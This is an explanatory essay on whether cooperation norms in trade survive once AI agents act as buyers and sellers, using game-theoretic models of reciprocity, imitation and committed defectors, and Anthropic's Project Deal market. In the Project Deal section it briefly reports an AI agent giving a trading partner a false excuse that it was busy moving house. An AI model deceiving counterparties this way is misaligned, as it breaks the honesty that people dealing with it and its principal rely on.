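# Whether human cooperation norms survive when many economic actors are AI agents

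## Why do strangers cooperate at all, and what do AI agents change?

Cooperation norms are the shared rules by which people deal honestly with partners they could cheat. They matter most in trade between strangers, who can't rely on ties of friendship or family. Economists, biologists and psychologists have found several reasons why such trade mostly goes well. Cheats may meet the same partner again, lose their good reputation, be punished, or find that others stop cooperating too. Most of this work assumed that traders were human. AI agents, which are software systems that make and carry out economic decisions for an owner or on their own, have now begun to trade alongside people.

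Suppose a woman agrees to buy a used bicycle for $100 from a stranger in another city. The bicycle is worth $150 to her and $50 to him, so an honest deal leaves each of them $50 better off. They promise to send the money and the bicycle on the same day, but he could take her $100 and keep the bicycle, or she could receive the bicycle without sending the money. A lawsuit would cost more than the bicycle.

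An AI agent could do the selling instead. It would write the listing, answer the buyer's questions, haggle over the price, and then either book the courier or not. The amounts at stake would be the same, but the seller's reasons for keeping the promise might differ.

### Four games

Researchers reduce deals like this one to games with fixed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which means bearing a cost that benefits the partner, or to defect, which means keeping the gain and leaving the partner worse off. Two letters describe the game: g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, and l is the loss a cooperator suffers when the partner cheats. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, one player's payoffs are:

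| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −l = −1 |
| Player defects | 1 + g = 1.5 | 0 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 0 each, though each would have gotten 1 if both had cooperated. The gain from defecting is g = 0.5 against a cooperator and l = 1 against a defector. Economists call the two players' choices strategic complements when g is smaller than l, as it is here, and strategic substitutes when g is larger.

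The donation game is a simpler version in which helping costs the giver c and brings the receiver a larger benefit b. If c is $1 and b is $3, two players who help each other earn $2 each, a lone defector earns $3, a lone helper loses $1, and two defectors earn nothing. Dividing every payoff by b − c gives a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l both equal c/(b − c), here one half. A player therefore gains the same amount by defecting whether the partner helps or defects.

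A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four people have $10 each and may put it in a common pot, which the organiser doubles and shares equally among all four. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in. If all four contribute their $10, each ends with $20. If one keeps their $10, the other three end with $15 each and the free-rider ends with $25.

In the trust game, the players take turns. The first player has $10 and can either keep it or send it to the second, who receives $30. The second can then return $15, which leaves both better off, or keep everything. The bicycle purchase becomes a trust game once the woman agrees to pay first, and much online trade works the same way.

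### What holds cooperation up

Direct reciprocity is cooperation with a partner because the same partner can repay or retaliate later. A café that buys bread from one bakery every morning has little reason to leave a bill unpaid, because it would gain g once and lose the payoff of 1 from an honest deal every morning after. The motive can be wholly selfish. Direct reciprocity works only if partners are likely to meet again, recognise each other and remember what happened, and if there are not too many defectors.

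With indirect reciprocity, the reward or retaliation comes from someone other than the person you dealt with. The man posts the bicycle because the buyer will write a review, and later buyers will read it and treat him accordingly. This works only if the record is roughly true and stays attached to the trader, and if people act on it.

Costly punishment is harder to explain by self-interest, because the punisher also loses something. The economists Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why Social Preferences Matter* (2002), illustrate it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, responders rejected offers below 20% of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. A responder who rejects $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar to deprive the proposer of nine. Proposers seem to expect such rejections,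 because they offer substantially more than in a variant where the responder cannot refuse. The prospect of punishment therefore gives even selfish people a reason to behave well. The same would apply to an AI agent that pursued only its owner's profit, provided that the punishment cost the owner money.

A conditional cooperator contributes if others do and stops when they stop. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that plain altruism cannot explain this pattern, because an altruist is kind regardless of what others do. A related experiment, the gift exchange game, suggests how common such conditional cooperators are. An employer offers a wage, and the worker, who won't deal with that employer again, chooses how much costly effort to give in return. Roughly 40% of workers, and in some studies more than half, answered higher wages with more effort. A substantial fraction always chose what earned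 them the most. The pattern held even where subjects earned two to three times their monthly income in the experiment.

One objection is that people bring habits from everyday life, where they do meet again, into a laboratory where they do not. Fehr and Fischbacher tested this by having subjects play ten ultimatum games, each against a different opponent. In one condition, proposers could see how their current responder had behaved before, so responders could benefit from a reputation for toughness. In the other, they could not. The vast majority of subjects understood the difference. Fehr and Fischbacher add that reciprocity would matter for markets even if it were only a habit. But whether it is a habit may matter more than this suggests when AI agents are involved, because a habit people learned from dealing with other people could fade once many of their partners are software.

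A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think everyone should. If buyers come to believe that AI sellers do not send parcels, or that nobody owes an AI seller prompt payment, the norm of cooperation can lapse in that part of the market even if no AI agent has cheated.

### Three meanings of "no stake"

It is common to worry that an AI agent has "no stake" in honest dealing. The phrase covers three separate claims.

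One difference between AI agents and people is that the agents feel no guilt when they cheat, no shame when others find out and no anger when a partner cheats them. Guilt and shame keep some people honest when nobody is looking, and anger moves some to punish cheaters even when doing so leaves them worse off.

AI agents can also make identity less stable. A bad record hurts a trader who has to keep using the same name, but an agent's owner can close its account and open another, or run many copies at once. The owner can also swap the underlying model while keeping the name, so that the old record describes software that no longer does the trading.

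The last is about property. An agent that owns nothing has no deposit to forfeit and no wages for a court to seize.

Feelings, a lasting name and assets do not always occur together. A limited company feels nothing, but it has a name and assets, and people buy from companies every day. A tourist on the last day of a holiday has feelings and a bank account, but no lasting name among the local shopkeepers. None of the three determines how an agent behaves, since a vending machine lacks all of them and still delivers the drink. Whether an agent feels anything, whether it defects and whether anyone answers for it are therefore separate questions that each need their own evidence.

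Most AI agents also act for a principal, a person or firm that may have all three stakes. The man with the bicycle, for example, can feel ashamed, has a seller rating and has money in the bank. These stakes can influence the agent's conduct only if he learns what the agent did, he can change how it behaves, and the buyer can find him.

*Project Deal* (2026), a small market run by the AI company Anthropic, shows that the first two links can be weak even when everyone means well. Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each, and its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then wrote the listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees to approve anything. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each person had a 50% chance of being represented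 by a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, when the median price was $12. It got $65 for a broken folding bicycle that the weaker model sold for $38. Yet participants rated both models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the middle), so those with the weaker agent did not notice that they were doing worse.

Instructions had less effect than one might expect. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and one asked for a friendly manner because the others were coworkers and he wanted them to think well of him. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to what people paid or received once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. One agent excused a late reply by telling a trading partner that it had been busy moving into a new place, which was harmless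 but false.

The third link held throughout because the participants were colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods, and anybody with a complaint knew where to take it. Strangers online often don't know where to take a complaint. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, asks who is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction, and how anyone would confirm it. Most of the proposed remedies are schemes for establishing identity and assigning liability.

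### Adviser, representative or independent trader

How much of this applies depends on the software's role. When an AI system only advises, a person decides whether to trade, pays and takes the blame. The advice may be bad or even dishonest, but the person still has a conscience, and a reputation and money to lose.

An AI agent acting for a principal makes the decisions itself, within limits the principal sets. Those limits can be narrow (buy this bicycle for at most $100) or loose, as they were in Anthropic's market. Many agents may also have the same owner. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of mixed human and AI populations usually treat the artificial agents as independent, whereas real ones may belong to one company or serve one interest group and act in concert. A thousand agents with the same owner may all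 carry out one trader's policy. That could make a dishonest policy more damaging, but it could also give the owner more to lose if buyers can tell whose agents they are.

An AI agent trading on its own account would keep its proceeds and answer to no principal. Such an agent comes closest to having "no stake", but it would still need to hold funds to trade, and someone could in principle take them. No agent in Anthropic's market quite fits this description. One participant let her agent buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, but the money came from her budget.

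### How far AI agents trade in late 2026

AI agents were still placing very few consumer retail orders at the end of November 2026. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Over the same days a year earlier, it had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about 2,000 times as much. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions. Agent orders grew steeply, but from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts only orders that an agent completes from search to payment, found 197 times as many on the firm's merchant network as in the 2025 peak season. Shoppers use AI much more for advice than for placing orders. On Cyber Monday, visits to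 US retail sites through links from AI services were up 91% on the year before, and those visitors were far more likely to buy than others, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

People's limited trust in AI agents and the agents' limited competence both hold back delegation. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. When the card network Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some sellers also keep agents out. Amazon blocks other companies' agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Figures on AI agents that sell or bargain are scarcer, and Anthropic's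 market was a pilot among volunteers.

The forecasts are much larger. MediaPost's *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026) reports a forecast that agents will drive $100 billion in sales by 2027. The World Economic Forum article cites analysts, including McKinsey, who estimate that trade through agents could "orchestrate" $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions worldwide by 2030.

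Words like "drive" and "orchestrate" are vague enough to include sales in which an AI system suggested the purchase and a person made it.

### Why the share matters

Even a small share of AI agents could matter, because the payoff from honesty depends on what other traders do. Game theorists call it frequency dependence when a behaviour's payoff depends on how common that behaviour is in the population.

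In the bicycle example, if buyers always pay first, a buyer gains $50 from an honest seller and loses $100 to a cheat. If one seller in ten cheats, paying first still earns her $35 on average. She breaks even when one in three cheats, and loses $10 on average when four in ten do. Once more than a third of sellers cheat, sensible buyers stop paying first, and honest sellers lose business along with the cheats. Cooperation can break down sooner because some conditional cooperators will stop cooperating once they see others getting away with cheating, even if they haven't lost money themselves.

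Even a few new entrants can therefore change how existing traders behave. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a small proportion of randomly acting bots to a network helped the people on it coordinate, and others in which players who always cooperated sustained cooperation among more self-interested players. The fixed behaviour helped the group in those cases, but a player that always defects is just as simple to build.

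## How many defectors can reciprocity withstand?

The damage constant defectors do depends on how many there are and how often partners meet again. Game theorists study this with the repeated donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats as the most basic model of reciprocity.

### The threshold for tit-for-tat

Suppose two traders play the donation game and, after each round, meet again with probability w. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is two rounds if w is 0.5 and five if it is 0.8. Some traders play tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. The others always defect.

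Two reciprocators help each other in every round, so each expects to earn (b − c)/(1 − w). A reciprocator who meets a defector pays c once and then stops helping. The defector gains b once and nothing afterwards, and two defectors earn nothing from each other. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, a trader's expected earnings from the whole relationship are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
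|---|---|---|
| Trader plays tit-for-tat | 4 | −1 |
| Trader always defects | 3 | 0 |

Let x be the share of reciprocators in the market, and let traders meet at random. Reciprocators earn more than defectors if

x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c > xb.

Collecting the terms in x gives

x > c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators do better than defectors once they exceed 50% of the market at w = 0.5, or 12.5% at w = 0.8. If w is below c/b, here one third, the required share exceeds 100%, so defectors do better however many reciprocators there are.

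If traders gradually adopt whichever behaviour earns more, the threshold is a tipping point. *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2012) analyses a similar case in which every pair meets a fixed number of times. With four meetings, the whole population ends up reciprocating if more than 20% reciprocate at the start, and defecting if fewer than 20% do. With fewer than three meetings, reciprocity cannot take over.

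Experiments with people fit this picture fairly well. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that cooperation was more likely when it could be an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by abandoning it alone. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette) found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience.

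Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested a version of the threshold, defined as the confidence a player needs in the others before trying to cooperate is worth the risk. They varied the payoffs and the number of players, since cooperating is riskier when more people have to join in. In all four comparisons where the model predicted a difference, behaviour moved in the predicted direction. But when subjects could exchange messages before playing, ongoing cooperation rose from under 1% to 80% in a game where the model predicted little cooperation. Messages did not help where cooperation was barely an equilibrium. The threshold therefore describes traders who have to guess what their partners will do, and those who can talk first may cooperate much more.

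### Adding AI agents

Suppose a fixed share a of all traders are AI agents that always defect, people can't tell them from humans in advance, and people copy only other people. If a share h of the humans reciprocate, reciprocators make up h(1 − a) of the market, which must exceed the earlier threshold. At w = 0.5 and a = 0.3, h must exceed 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. At the same w, once AI agents make up half the market, reciprocating can't be more profitable than defecting, even if every human reciprocates.

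If the AI agents play tit-for-tat instead, reciprocators make up h(1 − a) + a of the market. At a = 0.3, about 29% of the humans then need to reciprocate. The table gives the share of humans needed in each case.

| AI share of traders | AI agents defect, w = 0.5 | AI agents reciprocate, w = 0.5 | AI agents defect, w = 0.8 | AI agents reciprocate, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
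| 10% | 56% | 44% | 14% | 3% |
| 30% | 71% | 29% | 18% | none |
| 50% | impossible | none | 25% | none |

Real AI agents would probably be a mixture of reciprocators and defectors. In this model, AI agents make reciprocity easier for humans to sustain if the share of them that reciprocate is above the original threshold, and harder if it is below. At w = 0.8, they would help even if only one in five reciprocated.

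The length of relationships matters more than the number of defectors. At w = 0.8, making 30% of traders constant defectors raises the required share of humans from 12.5% to 18%. Reducing w from 0.8 to 0.5 raises that share to 50% without adding any defectors. Frequently replacing agents' accounts, so that partners could not find each other again, could do more harm than a large number of dishonest agents.

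### If people also copy AI agents

People may imitate successful AI agents as well as successful neighbours. Modellers often describe imitation with the Fermi rule, under which a trader compares earnings with one other trader and copies that trader's behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is how much more the other trader earned, and β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. At β = 0, the trader copies with probability one half, regardless of earnings. At very high β, the trader almost always copies someone who earned more and almost never copies someone who earned less.

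If people copy AI agents as well as humans, the share of humans who must reciprocate rises from 71% to about 80% at β = 10, again with w = 0.5, a = 0.3 and AI agents that always defect. At β = 1, reciprocity dies out even if every human starts out practising it. People then often copy a defector who earned less than they did, and because the AI agents never copy anyone, these mistakes push humans towards defection.

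People do seem to imitate carelessly. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) cites an experiment in which subjects failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time. Earnings can also be hard to compare, as in Anthropic's market, where people with the weaker agent did not notice that they were getting worse deals. And an AI agent might earn more than its human rivals because it works faster or costs less to run. People who copied everything it did would then copy its dishonesty too, even though that was not why it earned more.

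When AI agents are helpful, copying them without regard to their earnings can spread cooperation. Zimmaro (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, reports more cooperation when people can identify AI agents and disregard how well those agents perform. This makes sense if the agents are generous and earn little, because people who compared earnings would not copy them. If the agents defect and earn less than reciprocators, ignoring earnings would instead help defection spread.

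### When a minority decides the outcome

So far, traders have cared only about what they earn. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue that when some people are selfish and others care about fairness, the larger group doesn't always determine the outcome, because each group's behaviour changes the other's incentives. A selfish minority can lead the majority to act selfishly, and a fair-minded minority can lead a selfish majority to cooperate. The second case occurs in the tit-for-tat model, where at w = 0.8 a purely selfish trader does best by reciprocating once one partner in eight does so.

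One of their market examples shows the first case by adding a second responder to the ultimatum game. The proposer needs only one of the two to accept. A fair-minded responder who turns down $1 out of $10 can no longer be sure of punishing the proposer, because the other may take the dollar. If she expects that, she may accept too, even though she still thinks the offer unfair, because rejecting it costs her a dollar and achieves nothing. A proposer who foresees this can offer both responders very little.

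An AI agent that accepted any profitable offer would have the same effect on human sellers competing with it. The sellers would still have the same sense of fairness but could no longer act on it, even though the agent had not cheated anyone.

A minority's influence depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if people gain more from taking them when others do too, so a minority's behaviour spreads. If people gain less, the actions are substitutes, and the majority offsets what the minority does. For example, if a few overconfident firms rush into a new market, cautious firms have a reason to stay out, and the total number of firms may hardly change.

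Repetition makes actions in the donation game complements, whereas in a single game they are neither complements nor substitutes. In the table for w = 0.5, a trader gains 1 by defecting against a defector but loses 1 by defecting against a reciprocator. A minority of AI agents can therefore shift what everyone else does in repeated trade, toward either cooperation or defection.

In some cooperation problems, a person does better to cooperate when the other won't. If snow blocks a road that two neighbours share, each would rather clear it alone than stay stuck, but would most like the other to do it. Game theorists call this the hawk-dove or snowdrift game. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found that adding players who always cooperate made the others cooperate less in such games when players attended closely to earnings. By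 the same logic, agents that never helped could lead people to do more of the work. People would still clear the road, though they might resent it.

### Agents that always help

Researchers have mostly modelled mixed populations to find out whether well-behaved AI agents could improve human behaviour. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays only once, so partners cannot retaliate. Its "Samaritan" agents help everyone, while its "discriminatory" agents help cooperators and defect against defectors. The basic model assumes that discriminatory agents can always tell the two apart.

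Samaritans don't make cooperation more profitable, since a defector gains just as much from their help. They encourage cooperation only by setting an example that people may copy. In a donation game with c = 1, the model's general formula implies that all humans end up cooperating once Samaritans make up more than 1 − e^(−β) of the population. The shorter expression printed in the paper doesn't follow from that formula. The required share is about 10% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5.

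Discriminatory agents instead influence people through their earnings. If these agents make up a share α of the population, a person who cooperates pays c and receives b when meeting one of them, or αb on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating raises a person's earnings once the agents exceed a third of the population. This is consistent with calculations by Booker and colleagues for 100 humans, in which Samaritans did more good when people gave little weight to earnings and discriminatory agents did more when people gave earnings a lot of weight.

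Results in other models also depend heavily on the imitation rule. In *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013), a single player who always cooperates is enough for cooperation to eventually take over a finite population, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection can never become permanent among the other players because they can always copy the cooperator, but the takeover may take impractically long.

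Cardillo and Masuda also examined the stag hunt, a game in which a player benefits from cooperating only if enough others cooperate. Repeated trade between reciprocators and defectors has the same structure. In a very large population, about 40 committed cooperators per 100 ordinary players were enough to eliminate the outcome in which nearly all the ordinary players defect. When earnings influenced players' choices less, about 8 per 100 were enough. They found no such critical mass in the prisoner's dilemma when players met at random and followed the Fermi rule.

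In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated 1,024 players who chose whether to contribute to a common pot in groups of five. In a group of that size, contributing a dollar pays the contributor only if the pot multiplies contributions at least fivefold. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher earnings passed on their behaviour more often, but AI agents did not pass on theirs at all.

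Agents that always contributed did not change this threshold. They put more money into the pot, but a human still gained by holding back, whatever the others did. In a second version, each human set how likely the surrounding agents were to contribute, at no personal cost. The humans evolved to make the agents contribute while holding back themselves. This is a plausible danger with delegation, although real owners would usually pay for their own agents' contributions.

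Only agents that mimicked the human in their group changed what humans did. If a share ρ of the other k group members mimic a player, each dollar the player contributes brings ρk more dollars with it. Contributing therefore pays once the multiplication factor r reaches

(k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In groups of five, the required factor falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of the other members are mimics, and to about 1.7 when half are. Hintze and Adami assume that the mimics observe and copy the player perfectly. A real agent would have to predict the player's choice or infer it from past behaviour, so it could make mistakes or be fooled.

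### Generous or strict

Unconditional generosity can also backfire. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 players who deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and also give up some of their payoff to check what others tell them. On a square grid where players interact only with their neighbours, making 13% of them permanent truth-tellers raised the share of deceivers among the rest to about 85%, because deceivers had more people to exploit. Making 29% of players permanent checkers had the opposite effect, with about 66% of the rest telling the truth. Adding more permanent players of either kind weakened the effect. The model's payoffs measure advantage over the partner rather than money, which favours deception, so these percentages would not apply directly to trade.

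Strict agents also outperformed generous ones in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), which returns to the ultimatum game. The model had 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who never swapped roles. Proposers offered either 50% or 10% of the money, and receivers either insisted on 50% or accepted 10%. The researchers added Samaritan AI agents that always offered half or always insisted on half. Humans copied humans and AI agents in their own role under the Fermi rule, and occasionally changed their behaviour at random.

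At β = 0.1, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make fairness prevail among both proposers and receivers in the long run. A single generous AI proposer made proposers fair but only some of the receivers strict. At β = 100, generous proposers had no effect on their own, and fairness required about 58 strict receivers. Only about 8 AI proposers were needed when they offered half only to receivers who would insist on it. However, these proposers achieved near-complete fairness in only about half of the parameter combinations tested, and the model assumes that they know every receiver's intentions in advance.

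The figure of 58 needs some caution. If all 100 human receivers accept low offers and 58 AI receivers refuse them, a low offer still earns the proposer 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair one. Fair offers earn more only when over 80 AI receivers refuse low offers. The model's result at 58 therefore cannot come only from proposers following their profits, and also depends on rare runs of people copying less successful players over an unlimited time.

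The model also pairs each proposer with one receiver at a time. Under the competition that Camerer and Fehr describe, an undemanding receiver could accept a low offer that a strict one would reject. Strict AI sellers might therefore protect fair prices in one-to-one bargaining but just lose customers in an open market.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which AI agents that acted fairly drew as much cooperation from people as other humans did. Selfish and unconditionally cooperative agents drew less, which gives some support to the case against pure generosity.

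### Agents that adapt and people who think

These models all give AI agents a fixed rule, but Han and colleagues note that AI systems can change their behaviour at an unprecedented rate. A profit-seeking agent would stop defecting where reciprocity earned more. If every AI agent adapted this way, they would no longer form a permanent block of defectors, and the original threshold would again apply to the whole market. Constant defectors are therefore close to a worst case when reciprocators are common. When reciprocators are scarce, adaptive agents would also learn to defect, perhaps sooner than people would.

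The speed of change matters most when many agents change together. Suppose w is 0.5, AI agents make up 30% of traders, and 60% of the humans reciprocate. If all the agents defect, reciprocators make up 42% of the market, below the 50% threshold. If one company's software update makes all the agents reciprocate, the share jumps to 72%. A later update could reverse this overnight. Models in which individuals change one at a time cannot reproduce such jumps.

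The threshold doesn't depend on imitation, because it only compares what two behaviours earn. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* similarly argues that cooperation researchers usually assume all agents learn in the same way, but that mechanisms that make cooperation pay should work however agents learn. The results for Samaritans are more fragile, because they depend on people copying agents that earn less than they could.

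Some people reciprocate even when defecting would earn them more. About 40% of workers did so in the gift exchange experiments. Suppose the same share of humans does so in a market where 30% of traders are AI agents that always defect. Committed reciprocators then make up 28% of all traders. At w = 0.8, this is well above the threshold of 12.5%, so selfish people also do best by reciprocating. At w = 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%, and selfish people do better by defecting. Any conditional cooperators among the 40% might then stop cooperating too.

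Honest mistakes also undermine reciprocity. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally fails to deliver, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, which halves their average earnings. A more forgiving rule avoids this but gives defectors more chances to cheat. Since AI shopping agents still fail at many ordinary tasks, their partners may often have to decide whether a missing parcel was an error or a fraud.

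The assumption that traders meet at random is the easiest one for people to escape. If buyers can recognise AI agents, they can avoid them or ask them to deliver first, while continuing to trust other people. The original threshold would then apply to human reciprocity, however many AI agents defected. Buyers can also stay with partners who have treated them well. Both remedies require traders to recognise their partners. In a large market where nobody can do that, even a few committed defectors may undo cooperation.

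## Can a few committed defectors undo cooperation in a large anonymous market?

Where traders meet at random and can't recognise each other, a cheated trader can retaliate only by treating later partners worse, most of whom did nothing wrong. Game theorists have shown that even this crude retaliation can sustain cooperation if every trader cares only about their own long-run earnings, but it fails once a few traders defect no matter what.

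### Cooperation by contagion

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proposed what economists now call contagion strategies. Each trader cooperates until they take part in a deal where someone defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defector turns one partner, and those two can then turn two more, so the number of defectors can at most double each round. Defection therefore needs at least 14 rounds to reach 10,000 traders and at least 20 to reach a million.

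A trader who cheats gains g at once but later meets partners who have also started to defect. If traders care enough about the future, none wants to start the spread of defection. Defection spreads so fast that the patience required rises only slowly with the size of the market (Wolitzky 2022, *Cooperation in Large Societies*).

It is less obvious that the victim would retaliate. After one bad deal, she has reason to think nearly everyone else is still honest. By continuing to cooperate, she could slow the spread of defection and enjoy the honest market for longer. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that Kandori's strategy overcomes the temptation to keep cooperating only if l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large. In a big market, l would have to be implausibly large.

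*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved the problem by softening the punishment. After each round, a public random signal may announce an amnesty, and all traders then return to cooperating. The chance of an amnesty is set so that a trader who has seen no defection is just willing to keep cooperating. A trader who has seen a defection then prefers to defect, because one more defector does less damage when others are already spreading defection. Ellison also showed that very patient traders can sustain cooperation without the signal.

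Amnesties make the system tolerant of mistakes, since an accidental defection disrupts trade only until the next amnesty. But Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) found in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* that such mistakes still reduce traders' welfare, and do so faster under contagion than in a fixed partnership.

A trader who defected by accident cooperates again after an amnesty, but one who always defects cheats the next partner, and defection starts to spread again. Ellison warned that if even one player were "crazy" enough to always defect, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation" (quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*). Traders who suspect that there are many such defectors have little reason to resume cooperating.

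Contagion also works poorly in one-sided deals. If the buyer pays first, a buyer who has been cheated once would have to stop buying from everyone, even when that means turning down good deals with sellers who are probably honest. Wolitzky describes a fix by Deb and González-Díaz, in which punishment starts only after a long opening phase. By then, a cheated buyer can believe that many others have been cheated too.

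### Why no other strategy does better

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that no strategy, even one cleverer than contagion, can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous market with a few committed defectors. In the simplest version of their model, each of N traders is a committed defector with probability z, independently of the others. The rest are rational, meaning they maximise their own long-run earnings. Traders may see everything that happens in the market, but they can't treat one trader differently from another.

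In a market of 10,000 traders where z is 1% and g and l both equal 1, mutual cooperation pays 1, cheating a cooperator pays 2 and being cheated pays −1. If there are 100 committed defectors and a rational trader copies them from the first round on, the market behaves exactly as if she were the 101st.

The other traders could try to deter her by reacting to the total. They might all stop cooperating once there are at least 101 constant defectors, for example. Her decision then matters only if exactly 100 of the others are committed defectors, and the chance of that is about 4%. No other cut-off would give her a noticeably larger chance of tipping the balance. Sugaya and Wolitzky's measure of how detectable her copying is, written Δ, equals the largest such chance. In a large market it is about

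Δ ≈ 1/√(2πNz(1 − z)).

Since payoffs range from −1 to 2, other traders' reactions to her copying can lower her payoff by at most 3Δ per round on average, or about 0.12. Otherwise, she would earn what a committed defector earns. In equilibrium, copying can't raise her payoff, so committed defectors can earn at most about 0.12 more per round than rational traders.

But with these payoffs, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator who faces the same mix of partners. If rational traders cooperated half the time, committed defectors would out-earn them by 0.5 per round. For the gap to stay below 0.12, rational traders can cooperate at most 12% of the time. The general formula adds another Δ because there may be no committed defectors, which raises the limit to 4Δ, or 16%.

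The trader compares two ways of behaving over her whole time in the market, and the argument holds however much weight she puts on later rounds. The table shows the highest level of cooperation possible among rational traders in markets of different sizes.

| Number of traders | 1% committed defectors | 10% committed defectors | 50% committed defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | 53% | 32% |
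| 10,000 | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, and actual cooperation could be much lower. Under plain contagion strategies, a single committed defector eventually ends cooperation, and a market of 10,000 with z at 1% will almost certainly contain one.

In a large anonymous market, the number of traders matters more than the share who are committed defectors. With 10,000 traders, cooperation is already rare when 1% are committed defectors, so raising the share to 50% can reduce it only slightly. If partners recognise each other and play tit-for-tat, cooperation could survive even when half of all traders are AI agents that always defect, provided relationships last long enough. Cooperation would also be rare in an all-human anonymous market of 10,000 with 1% committed defectors, so AI agents could do more harm by making trade anonymous than by adding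 to the number of defectors.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier working paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), gives a related formula that limits rational traders' earnings to 2Δ when g and l are both 1. If a large market contains even one committed defector on average, Δ is about 0.37, so rational traders can earn at most 74% of what full cooperation would pay.

Adding well-behaved AI agents would not change this. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the proof to markets where some players are committed to other strategies, such as always cooperating. The rational traders still almost always defect, as long as the number of constant defectors is uncertain. The same logic also undermines price-fixing, which can help customers. In a standard model of competing producers, if some firms might ignore the cartel, the industry's profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

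The theorem covers only traders who maximise their earnings. People like the workers who repaid generous wages in the gift exchange experiments might keep cooperating in an anonymous market. The conditional cooperators among them, however, would probably stop once most other traders defected.

### What if everyone knew the number of defectors?

The proof depends on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st would be detectable. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a market in which everyone knows that the number is even, so one trader imitating the defectors would make it odd. They call this case artificial, but it shows that a large number of defectors need not destroy cooperation if the number is predictable. In the working paper, they expect that sufficiently patient traders could then cooperate, though they did not prove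 it. With g and l at 1 and 30% of traders defecting, cooperation would earn rational traders about 0.4 per round.

None of this work considers AI agents, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. Suppose a platform with 7,000 human traders and 3,000 AI agents labels the agents and publishes both numbers. If all the agents always defected and all the humans were rational, there would be exactly 3,000 committed defectors, and the theorem would no longer rule out cooperation.

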